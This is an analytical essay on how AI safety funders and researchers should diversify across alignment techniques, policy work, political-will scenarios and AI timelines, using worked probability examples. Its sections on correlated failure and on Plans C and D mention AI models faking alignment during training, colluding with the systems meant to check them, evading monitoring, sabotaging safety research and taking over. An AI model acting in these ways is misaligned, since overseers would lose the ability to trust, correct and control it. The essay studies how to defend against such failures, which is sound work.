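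### Why a large funder should diversify

Funders usually take the best opportunities first, so extra money for one approach achieves less and less, which economists call diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives the example of alignment research, where the first $10 million will probably have more impact than an increase from $100 million to $110 million.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that the returns to a whole field are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of its resources brings roughly the same benefit. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and the harder problems are no more valuable than the easier ones. The first ten problems cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion, for the same benefit each time. The logarithmic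 pattern is an average over many problems, so it fits alignment research as a whole better than it fits a single team's work.

Now take a funder with $100 million to divide between two approaches. Call the amounts x₁ and x₂, and let w₁ and w₂ measure how promising the approaches are, counting both their chance of working and how much they would achieve. With logarithmic returns, the total value is:

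w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂)

One more dollar for an approach adds w/x, the slope of its curve. If the slopes differ, the funder can do better by moving money to the approach with the steeper slope. The best split therefore makes w₁/x₁ equal w₂/x₂, which gives each approach a share of the budget equal to its share of the total promise. If one approach is three times as promising as the only other, it gets 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the budget.

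If a funder gave the favourite $90 million and the rival $10 million, the next dollar would do three times as much good for the rival (1/10 against 3/90). With an even split, it would do three times as much good for the favourite. If the favourite were 100 times as promising, it should get 99% of the money. The formula stops making sense near zero funding, where it implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable, so it isn't a reason to fund every proposed idea.

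*Concave and convex altruism* points out that diminishing returns can make a risk-neutral funder look cautious with money. Such a funder should refuse to bet its budget on a fair coin toss, because the money it might lose would do more good than the money it might win.

### Why a small donor shouldn't

A donor with $1,000 can't use up the best opportunities in an approach that already receives millions. Suppose other funders have put $85 million into the favourite and $15 million into the rival. The next dollar is worth 3/85, or about 0.035, to the favourite and 1/15, or about 0.067, to the rival. A $1,000 gift hardly changes either figure, so the whole gift should go to the rival, even though it is the less promising approach. This remains true until the rival has received about $13 million more.

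In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defended dividing Open Philanthropy's money among very different causes, but he didn't think an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year should do the same. Small donors have little reason to split a gift unless they are averse to risk or ambiguity in the ways Buchak describes.

Small donors may even have a reason to seek more variance. Investigating a grant properly can take as long for $1,000 as for $100,000. In a donor lottery, 100 people might each put in $1,000, and a random draw gives one of them control of the $100,000. Everyone still directs $1,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research, and the larger sum makes it worthwhile.

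Small donors who invest money to give later should also consider the whole field's investments. *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* recommends that they pay particular attention to assets that don't rise and fall with what other altruists own. This seems especially relevant to AI safety, since much of its future funding may come from Anthropic shares.

### A researcher with one career

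A researcher is in much the same position as a small donor. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining the best way to distribute everyone in the community across the good opportunities, then taking the job that moves the community closest to that distribution. A researcher following this advice would look for the good opportunity that others neglect most, rather than the one that is best in general.

The answer also depends on who else could do each job. Suppose an interpretability lab and a policy institute each have one opening. A senior researcher would produce 10 units of value a year at the lab and 8 at the institute, while a colleague would produce 9 at the lab and 3 at the institute. If the senior researcher takes the lab job and the colleague takes the institute job, they produce 13 units in total. If they swap, they produce 17, even though the senior researcher would produce more at the lab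 than the colleague would, and more there than at the institute.

This works only if the colleague will take the lab job. If not, the senior researcher should take it and produce 10 units instead of 8. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* likewise says that comparative advantage matters when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of positions, and that otherwise they should do whatever has the most impact at the margin.

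Coordination can also justify more unusual careers, because one person's discovery of a promising new approach is worth more if hundreds of others can switch to it. As a very rough guide, 80,000 Hours would put 5% to 30% of a community's resources into gaining information. In a community of 3,000 people, that would mean 150 to 900 people exploring full time, which is probably more than there are now.

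A researcher who cares about the field's success should be fairly relaxed about choosing a project that will probably fail, because other people are pursuing the alternatives. But if it fails, the researcher still has to find another job. Funders who want variety could take on some of that risk, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does when it gives scientists two more years of funding after dropping them.

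### When approaches fail together

Suppose five approaches to alignment each have a 20% chance of working. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

But if they all succeed or all fail together, the chance is only 20%, and the last four approaches add nothing. This tendency to fail together, called correlated failure, usually comes from an assumption that several approaches share.

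Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose all five approaches can work only if AI's abilities improve gradually, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it does, each approach has a 40% chance of working. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%. Adding more approaches that depend on gradual improvement could never raise this above 50%.

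The field can now add a sixth approach, and there are two candidates. One is like the existing approaches and has a 20% chance of working. The other has a 10% chance, but that chance doesn't depend on gradual progress or on how the other approaches do. Although the second candidate is half as likely to work, it would raise the field's chance of success more than three times as much, by 5.4 percentage points rather than 1.6.

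A funder who chooses the safest bets one at a time can end up with projects that all look good for the same reason and could all fail from a single cause. This is probably the best argument against choosing that way.

The calculation assumes that someone will recognise the approach that works and use it. Developers can partly avoid this problem by using several protections at once, which engineers call defence in depth, so that a system causes harm only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail once in 10 billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail 10% of the time, and the single technique is ten times safer.

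### How much do alignment techniques overlap?

Dung and Mai, two researchers at German universities, tried to find out how much today's techniques depend on the same assumptions. They considered seven conditions that might defeat an alignment technique:

- Companies won't pay its "safety tax", meaning the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. Building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be very safe, for example, but almost nobody would agree to it.
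- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with the systems that are supposed to check them.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
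- A model that behaves well in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

They then asked whether each condition would create a real chance of failure for each of seven techniques. They reasoned from published research and ran no new experiments. For example, they decided that collusion can't defeat reinforcement learning from human feedback, because no other AI does the rating. They thought a large enough rise in the AI's ability could defeat it, because people can't judge work far beyond their own skill.

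| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge answers, dangerous generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | all of the above, plus collusion |
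| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to do better than its supervisor | the same six |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge answers, dangerous generalisation; possibly cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | early deception, dangerous generalisation |
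| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | cost; possibly capability jumps and collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result | cost, dangerous generalisation |

The three techniques at the top are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. But they share five weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses, but companies may not be willing to pay for them. Debate and representation engineering are a promising pair because dangerous generalisation is the only weakness in the table that they share.

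Dung and Mai conclude from this that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that would fail when the others do. They also want more work on generalisation, because problems with it threaten every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

The result for the cheap techniques is fairly convincing because it has a simple explanation. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and they all need a supervisor who can recognise good behaviour. The rest of the table is less convincing because parts of it conflict with the text. Dung and Mai write in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as prone to neither. They also call capability jumps a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but the table marks this as unclear. If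 the text is right, the two expensive techniques look less impressive.

Techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail together. A sudden jump in ability might defeat one technique 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, yet both would get the same mark in the table. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. If models almost never collude, a technique gains very little from being immune to collusion. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring, evaluations and governance. They think these methods could add protection because they work so differently.

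Nobody seems to have good measurements to replace these judgments. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), recommends combining several ways of detecting misuse because their failures are somewhat independent. But it notes that research on combining two such techniques hadn't measured the benefit.

### Plans that can survive a wrong assumption

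An organisation's safety plan can have the same problem as a field's research. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Dickens, 2026) distinguishes depth-first plans from breadth-first ones. A depth-first plan is a series of steps that each depend on some condition, so the plan fails if any one of those conditions is false. A breadth-first plan includes actions that depend on different conditions. If action X needs only condition A, Y needs only B and Z needs only C, the plan can still succeed when two of the conditions are false.

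Dickens considers Google's plan the best from a leading AI company, but reads it as a chain of at least eight conditions:

1. AI improves fairly predictably, with no unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once new abilities appear, there is enough time to work out protections.
3. Google or someone else can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Evaluations can bring out dangerous abilities where they exist.
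5. Google can align the AI that it uses for alignment research, or can easily spot misalignment, or doesn't need that AI to be aligned.
6. Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI that is capable enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity.
8. Solving alignment doesn't require superintelligence.

If each of the plan's eight conditions had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. If they always held or failed together, that chance would rise to 90%. Correlation between assumptions therefore helps a plan that needs every step to work, although it makes a set of backup approaches less reliable.

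This reading makes Google's plan look more fragile than it is. The last four conditions concern using AI to solve alignment, which Shah and colleagues treat as a way to speed up research, not as their main aim. Without those four, the same arithmetic gives 66%. The plan also has two defences, since Google would try to train models to have the right goals and would monitor and restrict them in case the training failed. Dickens acknowledges that this is an example of breadth. Dickens also started the essay soon after April 2025 and finished it a year later, and acknowledges that the reading may be out of date.

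Dickens's criticism is strongest for the condition about jumps, because a jump in abilities could undermine both lines of defence. Shah and colleagues openly rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general abilities won't leap ahead after only modest increases in computing power and research. They need it to test their methods on each generation of models before the next arrives. They also concentrate on methods that fit current AI development, because powerful systems might arrive by 2030. That may be sensible for a company's main plan, but it leaves a gap for other funders to fill. Shah and colleagues think longer-term bets, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, are also worth some investment.

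Companies could start by publishing what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. Dickens also wants governments to require plans for a list of scenarios, including different speeds of AI progress. A reader of the essay suggested adding measures that take little effort and don't interfere with anything else, such as putting more stories about well-behaved AI into training data. Another reader doubted that spreading effort could help if an AI became wildly superhuman during a 16-hour training run with no warning. Every approach might fail under some conditions, and the only protection then is to make those conditions less likely.

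### Do technical and policy work fail independently?

Supporting both technical and policy work is a useful hedge for a funder only if one kind of work can succeed without the other. It isn't enough that the two can fail independently, as when a bill dies in committee but an interpretability method still works.

Often one approach can't succeed on its own. Suppose researchers have a 40% chance of finding a method that makes AI safe but much more expensive, and there is a 30% chance of a law or agreement that gets companies to use it. If both are necessary, the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, compared with 58% if either were enough.

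Both technical papers accept that their methods need political support. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification because they would fall behind, so they suggest publicly funded projects. They also call political action central to getting safety taxes paid. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and governance "equally if not more important". They point out that if only one developer protects its models against misuse, a criminal can switch to a competitor's.

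Policy also depends on technical work, which provides the tests that make rules enforceable. Better ways to train models towards chosen goals would give regulators more options.

When success requires both finding a method and getting it adopted, funding both isn't really diversification, because neither is useful without the other. The best place for extra money depends on which is further behind. In the example, adding 10 percentage points to the chance of finding the method raises the overall chance of success by 3 points, while adding 10 to the chance of adoption raises it by 4.

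Alignment research and policy can sometimes succeed without each other. Companies adopted training from human feedback without any law because it also made their products better. An enforced halt to AI development could work for a while without any solution to alignment, although inspectors would need tools to check compliance. Policy insures against the failure of alignment research only if it can stop or delay dangerous systems when there is no safe way to build them.

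Safety effort can also reduce the chance of conditions that defeat many techniques at once. In the example of the five approaches that need gradual progress, suppose a policy raised the chance of gradual progress from 50% to 60%. The chance that at least one approach works would rise by about 9 percentage points, far more than a sixth approach would add. Dung and Mai similarly say that political influence over the path of AI development could be enormously valuable, since capability jumps threaten most of the techniques they studied.

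### Dividing money between worldviews

Large funders must first decide how much to spend on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the funder divides its money between four broad outlooks, which prioritise global health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals.

People who hold these outlooks can value the same grant very differently. In 2016 Karnofsky cited GiveWell's estimate that about $100 spent preventing malaria could save one year of human life. Open Philanthropy's rough figures implied that a cent spent on campaigns for caged hens did as much good as one extra year of life for a hen. The campaigns were therefore 10,000 times better if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but did no good at all if hens can't suffer in any way that matters.

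Part of Karnofsky's case for funding both was diminishing returns. He guessed that, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a budget is split equally among ten causes, and the best achieves 5 units of good while the others achieve 1 each, for a total of 14. Putting the whole budget into the best cause would double its 5 units to 10. Concentrating the money achieves more only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

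The organisation now relies most on a moral argument. It doubts that outlooks that disagree about whose welfare counts can be compared neutrally, and accepts that dividing its money won't maximise impact by any single standard. Karnofsky had also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew who would be rich. Each might promise to share some of the money, because whoever became rich would lose only about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while everyone else would gain a great deal.

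That argument doesn't apply well to choices within AI safety. An interpretability researcher and a lobbyist may disagree completely about what will work, but they usually want to prevent the same catastrophe, so a funder can at least try to compare their work on one scale. The practical reasons apply better. A funder whose staff understand several approaches can move quickly when the evidence changes. A funder that makes more bets can also learn more from the results. If bets are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, ten bets will all fail 35% of the time, but 50 will all fail only about 0.5% of the time, so 50 failures would be good evidence that the estimated odds were wrong.

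But giving each outlook its own budget can waste money. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) argues that separate budgets lead a funder to act on inconsistent values and to miss changes that would be better under every outlook. Suppose $1 million saves 200 years of human life this year but only 100 next year, while the same sum helps 1 million hens this year and 2 million next year. A funder that spends $1 million on each cause each year will save 300 years of life and help 3 million hens. If it instead spent the full $2 million on people this year and on hens next year, it would save 400 years of life and help 4 million hens.

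Sempere knows of possible fixes but considers them hacks and suspects that the problem is more fundamental. The practical lesson for AI safety is to avoid rigid quotas. If a major bill is up for a vote this year and a much better tool for interpretability research will be ready next year, a funder that splits its money evenly between policy and interpretability in both years will probably do worse than one that spends more on policy this year and more on interpretability the next.

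### When every project is too small

The case for diversification relies on diminishing returns, but some projects have increasing returns at first. *Concave and convex altruism* compares this to stocking a zoo, where a whole lion or a whole zebra is much better than half of each. A project may have to pay for staff and equipment before it can achieve anything. Efforts to influence a yes-or-no decision may also achieve nothing until they are large enough to change the outcome. For example, a lobbying campaign that wins over 45% of the legislature might not change the law.

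Suppose a funder has $30 million and six independent approaches to choose from. Each needs $10 million for computing power and staff to have a 20% chance of working. Dividing the money equally would give each approach $5 million and achieve nothing. Fully funding three would give a 49% chance that at least one works. Giving the whole budget to one approach would be better only if the extra $20 million raised its chance of success from 20% to more than 49%.

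The usual rule of giving each dollar to whatever looks best at the margin can fail here, because the first few million dollars for a project may seem useless. The problem is harder for small donors, since a $1,000 gift to a $10 million project could be worth a lot if others give the rest and nothing if they don't. Crowdfunding platforms can help by holding everyone's money until the project reaches its target and returning it if the project falls short.

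## Choosing which futures to prepare for

The value of some projects, such as equipment for checking a treaty, depends on how the future turns out. Likewise, a research programme that takes eight years helps only if dangerous AI takes longer than that to arrive. Funders and researchers therefore have to choose which futures to prepare for, as well as which approaches to back.

The leverage of an effort in a given future is how much it would achieve if that future happened. A project's expected value is its leverage in each future times the probability of that future, added up over all futures. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a treaty, and the equipment for checking compliance would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 basis points with a treaty and by nothing without one. On average, the equipment would lower the risk by 2 basis points. A project that would lower the risk by 1 basis point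 in every future is a worse bet, even though it is certain to help.

### Where effort changes the odds most

Extra work usually matters most when the outcome is in doubt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this more exact with what he called the logistic success curve. Let x be the amount of good safety work people do, minus the amount the problem requires. The chance of success is then:

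p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

On this curve, each extra unit of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The slope of the curve gives the effect of a little more work on the chance of success:

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.0475 when it is 5% and 0.0099 when it is 1%. The same work therefore raises the chance of success about five times as much at 50% as at 5%, and 25 times as much as at 1%. The curve is symmetrical, so the work also helps little when success is already 95% likely. Yudkowsky used the curve to explain why a security expert might not bother to suggest small improvements to a careless project that was almost certain to fail.

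Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has pointed out that the curve implies different priorities for different people: those who think catastrophe is unlikely should prepare for futures worse than they expect, while those who think it is likely should prepare for futures better than they expect.

An optimist might put the overall risk at 10%, based on an 80% chance that AI will be easy to make safe, with a risk of 1%, and a 20% chance that it will be harder, with a risk of 46%. If a little extra work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount in both futures, it reduces the risk about 25 times as much in the harder one. That future is only a quarter as likely, but it accounts for 86% of the value of the extra work.

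A pessimist might hold the mirror image of these beliefs, giving an 80% chance to a future where the risk is 99% and a 20% chance to one where it is 54%, for an overall risk of 90%. The pessimist should also prepare mainly for the less likely future. Two people who disagree sharply about the danger can therefore agree to work on problems where the chance of success is close to 50%.

The curve is only an assumption. If alignment depends on a single insight, years of work might barely change the odds of success until someone has it. A month of research may achieve more on an easy problem than on a hard one. And if most researchers already work on futures with roughly even odds, the best remaining opportunities may be elsewhere. The curve is more useful as a warning against preparing only for the future that seems most likely.

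People's estimates of the risk also affect whether they think a grand plan is necessary. Karnofsky believes there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, he therefore recommends four kinds of work that could each improve the odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. People who expect failure by default are more likely to think that success requires several unusual things to go right together.

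*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a similar split. People who expect a race to superintelligence to end in catastrophe tend to work towards an international slowdown. Those who think a little safety effort might be enough, or that a slowdown would be even harder to get, tend to work on making the race safer. The two efforts don't conflict, and each hedges against the other's failure.

### Projects that help where help isn't needed

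A project that seems like a safe bet because it is useful in many futures may do most of its good in futures that would probably have gone well anyway. In the easy one of the optimist's two futures, where ordinary failures are the main danger, a general-purpose monitoring tool might remove 10% of the risk. In the harder one, where AI systems try to evade monitoring, it might remove only 0.1%. A more specialised project might remove none of the risk in the easy future but 2% in the harder one.

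| | Easy future (80% likely, 1% risk) | Harder future (20% likely, 46% risk) | Average cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 10 basis points | 4.6 basis points | 8.9 basis points |
| Specialised project | 0 | 92 basis points | 18.4 basis points |

The specialised project has an 80% chance of being irrelevant, but its expected value is still twice that of the monitoring tool, which helps in every future. A funder who considered only how many futures each project helps in would therefore choose the less valuable one.

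A robust project can still be the best choice. If the monitoring tool removed 3% of the risk in the harder future, it would be the better choice in both. But funders should ask what a project would do in the futures where things are going badly, because its average usefulness may not show this.

### Five plans for five levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, divided the future according to how hard governments and companies are trying. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he described four plans and a fifth case, Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Each depends on how much political will there is, and therefore on how much time people have for safety work. Different technical and policy projects fit each one:

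| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Useful technical work | Useful policy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Tools to verify an agreement; slow, fundamental alignment research | Negotiating, enforcing and maintaining the agreement |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Security against theft; alignment research that pays off quickly | Securing a lead over rivals and making sure developers use it for safety |
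| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Methods that are ready before the company pauses | Rules that make a pause less costly for the leader |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little | Cheap safeguards that need few computers and little help from colleagues | Protecting whistleblowers; persuading company leaders |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Evidence of danger that might change minds | Building political will |

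Greenblatt put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His estimate for Plan D, which was roughly the situation when he wrote, was about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. After considering how likely each plan was and how much risk it left, he concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D. He thought this made the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

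Plan C leaves little time for invention. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later wrote a roadmap for it, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company would keep improving its AI systems until they were capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. It would then pause, spend most of its lead making them trustworthy, and let them manage the development of their successors. Someone who can quickly test whether an AI is sabotaging safety research could contribute much more to this plan than a researcher whose alignment theory needs another five years.

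Plan D calls for even more modest projects. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined ten employees who worry about misalignment at a company that mostly doesn't. Their measures have to be cheap and cause colleagues very little trouble, or the company will reverse them. They can gather evidence of danger, put basic safeguards in place and do alignment research. They would have almost no use for an expensive method, even if it worked perfectly and would satisfy a strict regulator.

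### Should people prepare for a plan or make it more likely?

After focusing on Plans C and D, Greenblatt became one of six authors of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which recommends Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China slow AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is consistent with his earlier focus, because *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and it makes sense to recommend the best plan to governments while preparing for a worse one. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the six, put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20% (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Five of the six gave Plan D a 25 to 50% chance, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

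By then Greenblatt had also become less optimistic about Plan A. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives his newer estimate of the takeover risk under Plan A as about 19%, up from 7%. His estimate for Plan D was still about 45%.

The essay criticises the whole framework for treating political will as fixed, when advocates could change it. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and admits to the conflict of interest. The criticism is still a good one, and a simple formula shows why. If q is the probability of each plan and r is the risk under it, the total risk is:

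total risk = (q_A × r_A) + (q_B × r_B) + … + (q_E × r_E)

Technical work mostly lowers r, the risk under a plan. Policy work can lower r too, but much of its value comes from moving probability from dangerous plans to safer ones.

Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt gave Plan D a 28% chance. A technical project that cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44% would lower the total risk by 0.28 × 1 percentage point, or 28 basis points. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, where the estimated risk is 19%, would lower it by 0.01 × (45 − 19) percentage points, or 26 basis points. With the older estimate of 7% risk under Plan A, the campaign would lower the total risk by 38 basis points.

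These two achievements are about equally valuable, so the better choice depends on which is easier. Nobody has good evidence on how much effort it takes to make an international agreement one percentage point more likely, and a badly timed campaign could easily need ten times as much as a well-timed one. Technical researchers don't have a reliable estimate of the effort needed to cut the risk under Plan D either.

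Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the takeover risk under Plan C at about 20%. If that is right, moving a percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk by 25 basis points, almost as much as moving it from D to A. It is also probably easier to persuade one company to spend a few months on safety than to persuade the United States and China to slow down for a decade. That would support Greenblatt's emphasis on company leaders.

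Kokotajlo's estimates lead to a different conclusion:

| Risk of misaligned takeover | Greenblatt | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D | 45% | 90% |
| Plan C | 20% | 70% |
| Plan A | 19% | between 19% and 30% |

The estimates don't all rest on the same assumptions, so only the large differences between them mean much. Greenblatt estimates that nearly all of the benefit comes from getting from D to C. Kokotajlo estimates that this step removes about 20 percentage points of risk, and that getting from C to A removes at least another 40. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo therefore has much more reason to work on an international agreement than someone who agrees with Greenblatt.

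Their estimates also affect how much extra technical work would help. On the logistic curve, Greenblatt's 45% is close to the point where extra effort helps most. Kokotajlo's 90% gives Plan D a slope of only 0.09, compared with 0.21 for Plan C. So a technical researcher who shares Kokotajlo's pessimism should prepare mainly for futures where a company at least pauses, unless those futures are less than half as likely as Plan D. The roadmap for Plan C seems closer to the pessimists here, since it describes takeover as arguably the most likely outcome.

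Preparing for an international agreement would also change what technical people should do now. In the interview, Kokotajlo wanted engineers to build devices that verify what data centres are doing, and equipment that limits data centres to running existing AI systems instead of training new ones. His list for policy people included chip tracking, whistleblower protections and a rule that companies use no more than 20% of their computing power for research. Several of these would also help under Plans B and C, so they are better hedges than work that would be useful only under a treaty.

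Some of this policy work could make a later race worse. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the worry that if countries keep building data centres during a slowdown and the agreement then collapses, AI could improve much faster than if there had been no agreement. The review finds this worry unconvincing because researchers would also have learned more about alignment in the meantime. Even so, anyone weighing a campaign for an agreement should account for the chance that it won't last.

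### Early AI or late AI?

The plans describe how much time people might gain. People also disagree about when the critical period will start, and whether they should prepare for an early start even if a later one is more likely.

The usual argument for preparing for an early start is that few people are ready for it and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examined this by comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It also separated two ways to improve the future:

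value of preventing takeover = cut in takeover risk × value of the future if AI doesn't take over

value of improving the future = improvement if AI doesn't take over × chance that it doesn't

The first formula accounts for the fact that preventing a takeover does less good if the future is likely to go badly for another reason, such as a coup or a war. Arguments about timelines often leave this out.

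Two Forethought researchers each estimated the chance of a future close to the best possible, assuming that AI doesn't take over. They multiplied the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or cooperation. For 2035, one researcher's calculation was 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27.

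| Full automation by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order. The early date scores lower than 2035 largely because rapid progress makes it easier for a tiny group to seize power, and the late date scores lower largely because an authoritarian government is more likely to be in the lead.

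On these figures, the future without a takeover is worth about 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders are less likely to, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend large sums well. The community working on these problems has grown by about 10 to 25% a year. If that continued for eight years, it would be about two to six times as large, and by then AI systems might be doing some of the safety work that money can buy. Forethought therefore suggests that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. It suggests more tentatively that people who want to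 improve the future beyond preventing takeover focus on scenarios around 2045, since takeover is less likely in the later scenarios.

The researchers say they could have ranked the early scenario highest if they had made these estimates on a different day. Even perfect leverage estimates would leave out the probability of each scenario. A funder who thinks full automation is three times as likely before 2030 as in the mid-2030s should still favour the early period, unless a dollar would do more than three times as much good in the later one.

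### A broad distribution and a mixed portfolio

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that nobody should plan around a single date. Even Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting transformative AI soon, had a very wide forecast. It implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who treated the next term as certain because it is the most likely would be wrong almost two times in three.

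Ord's median forecast for when AI will transform the world is 2038, and he puts the chance of it happening within five years at about one in five. That chance is high enough that governments should do much more to prepare. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and started betting on it.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Starting a research field, training students or rising through a government department can also take years and then have enormous effects. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will remain the best about half the time after they take AI timelines into account.

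If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2035, there could also be new leading companies by then, a different kind of AI and a much stronger Chinese chip industry. A policy campaign built around the people now in charge might be useless, and so might an interpretability method that works only on today's models.

Greenblatt replied in the comments that he agrees about the wide uncertainty but still thinks most people should focus on AI arriving early. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks work has more leverage if AI comes early, because the field is more neglected, the risk is higher, and it is easier to plan for a world much like the present one. He expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, but thinks the reverse is less often true.

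The logistic curve supports putting more work into riskier futures only up to a risk of 50%. If an early arrival raises the risk from 20% to 45%, extra work has about 1.5 times as much effect. If it raises the risk from 70% to 90%, extra work has less than half as much effect. Greenblatt can consistently say that riskier futures deserve more work, but Kokotajlo would need another reason to say so.

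A simple comparison shows how much depends on the other two disagreements. Suppose a short project achieves 1 unit of good no matter when AI arrives, while a book achieves nothing if AI arrives within five years. To be the better choice, how much good would the book have to achieve if AI arrives later?

| | 20% chance of AI within five years | 50% chance of AI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal leverage early and late | 1.25 units | 2 units |
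| Three times as much leverage early | 1.75 units | 4 units |

With Ord's probability, a good long-term project can be the better choice even if early work has three times the leverage. Ord says it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best. With Greenblatt's probability and the higher leverage, only an exceptional book is worth writing. Their probabilities differ partly because their definitions do. Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world and that doubles the pace of science and technology, while Greenblatt's milestone could come earlier.

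### What has changed since the start of 2026

The forecasts have moved earlier since Forethought published its estimates in January. By late July, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and in September he gave the US Senate a similar estimate. Hamamoto also describes an August update in which the AI Futures Project found that AI was progressing about 70 to 90% as fast as its scenario *AI 2027* had predicted.

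That scenario came out in April 2025 and had AI automating its own development in 2027. Stretching the 33 months to the end of 2027 to fit the slower pace would put full automation between about April 2028 and March 2029. This is close to Kokotajlo's median, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because Kokotajlo's organisation wrote the scenario and measured the progress. The last parts of AI research may also be harder to automate than the first, which would make these dates too early.

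I would be wrong to treat any of these forecasts as a measurement of how much research AI can do without people.

 They do make it harder to defend a portfolio that gives the next three years only a small share of the effort.

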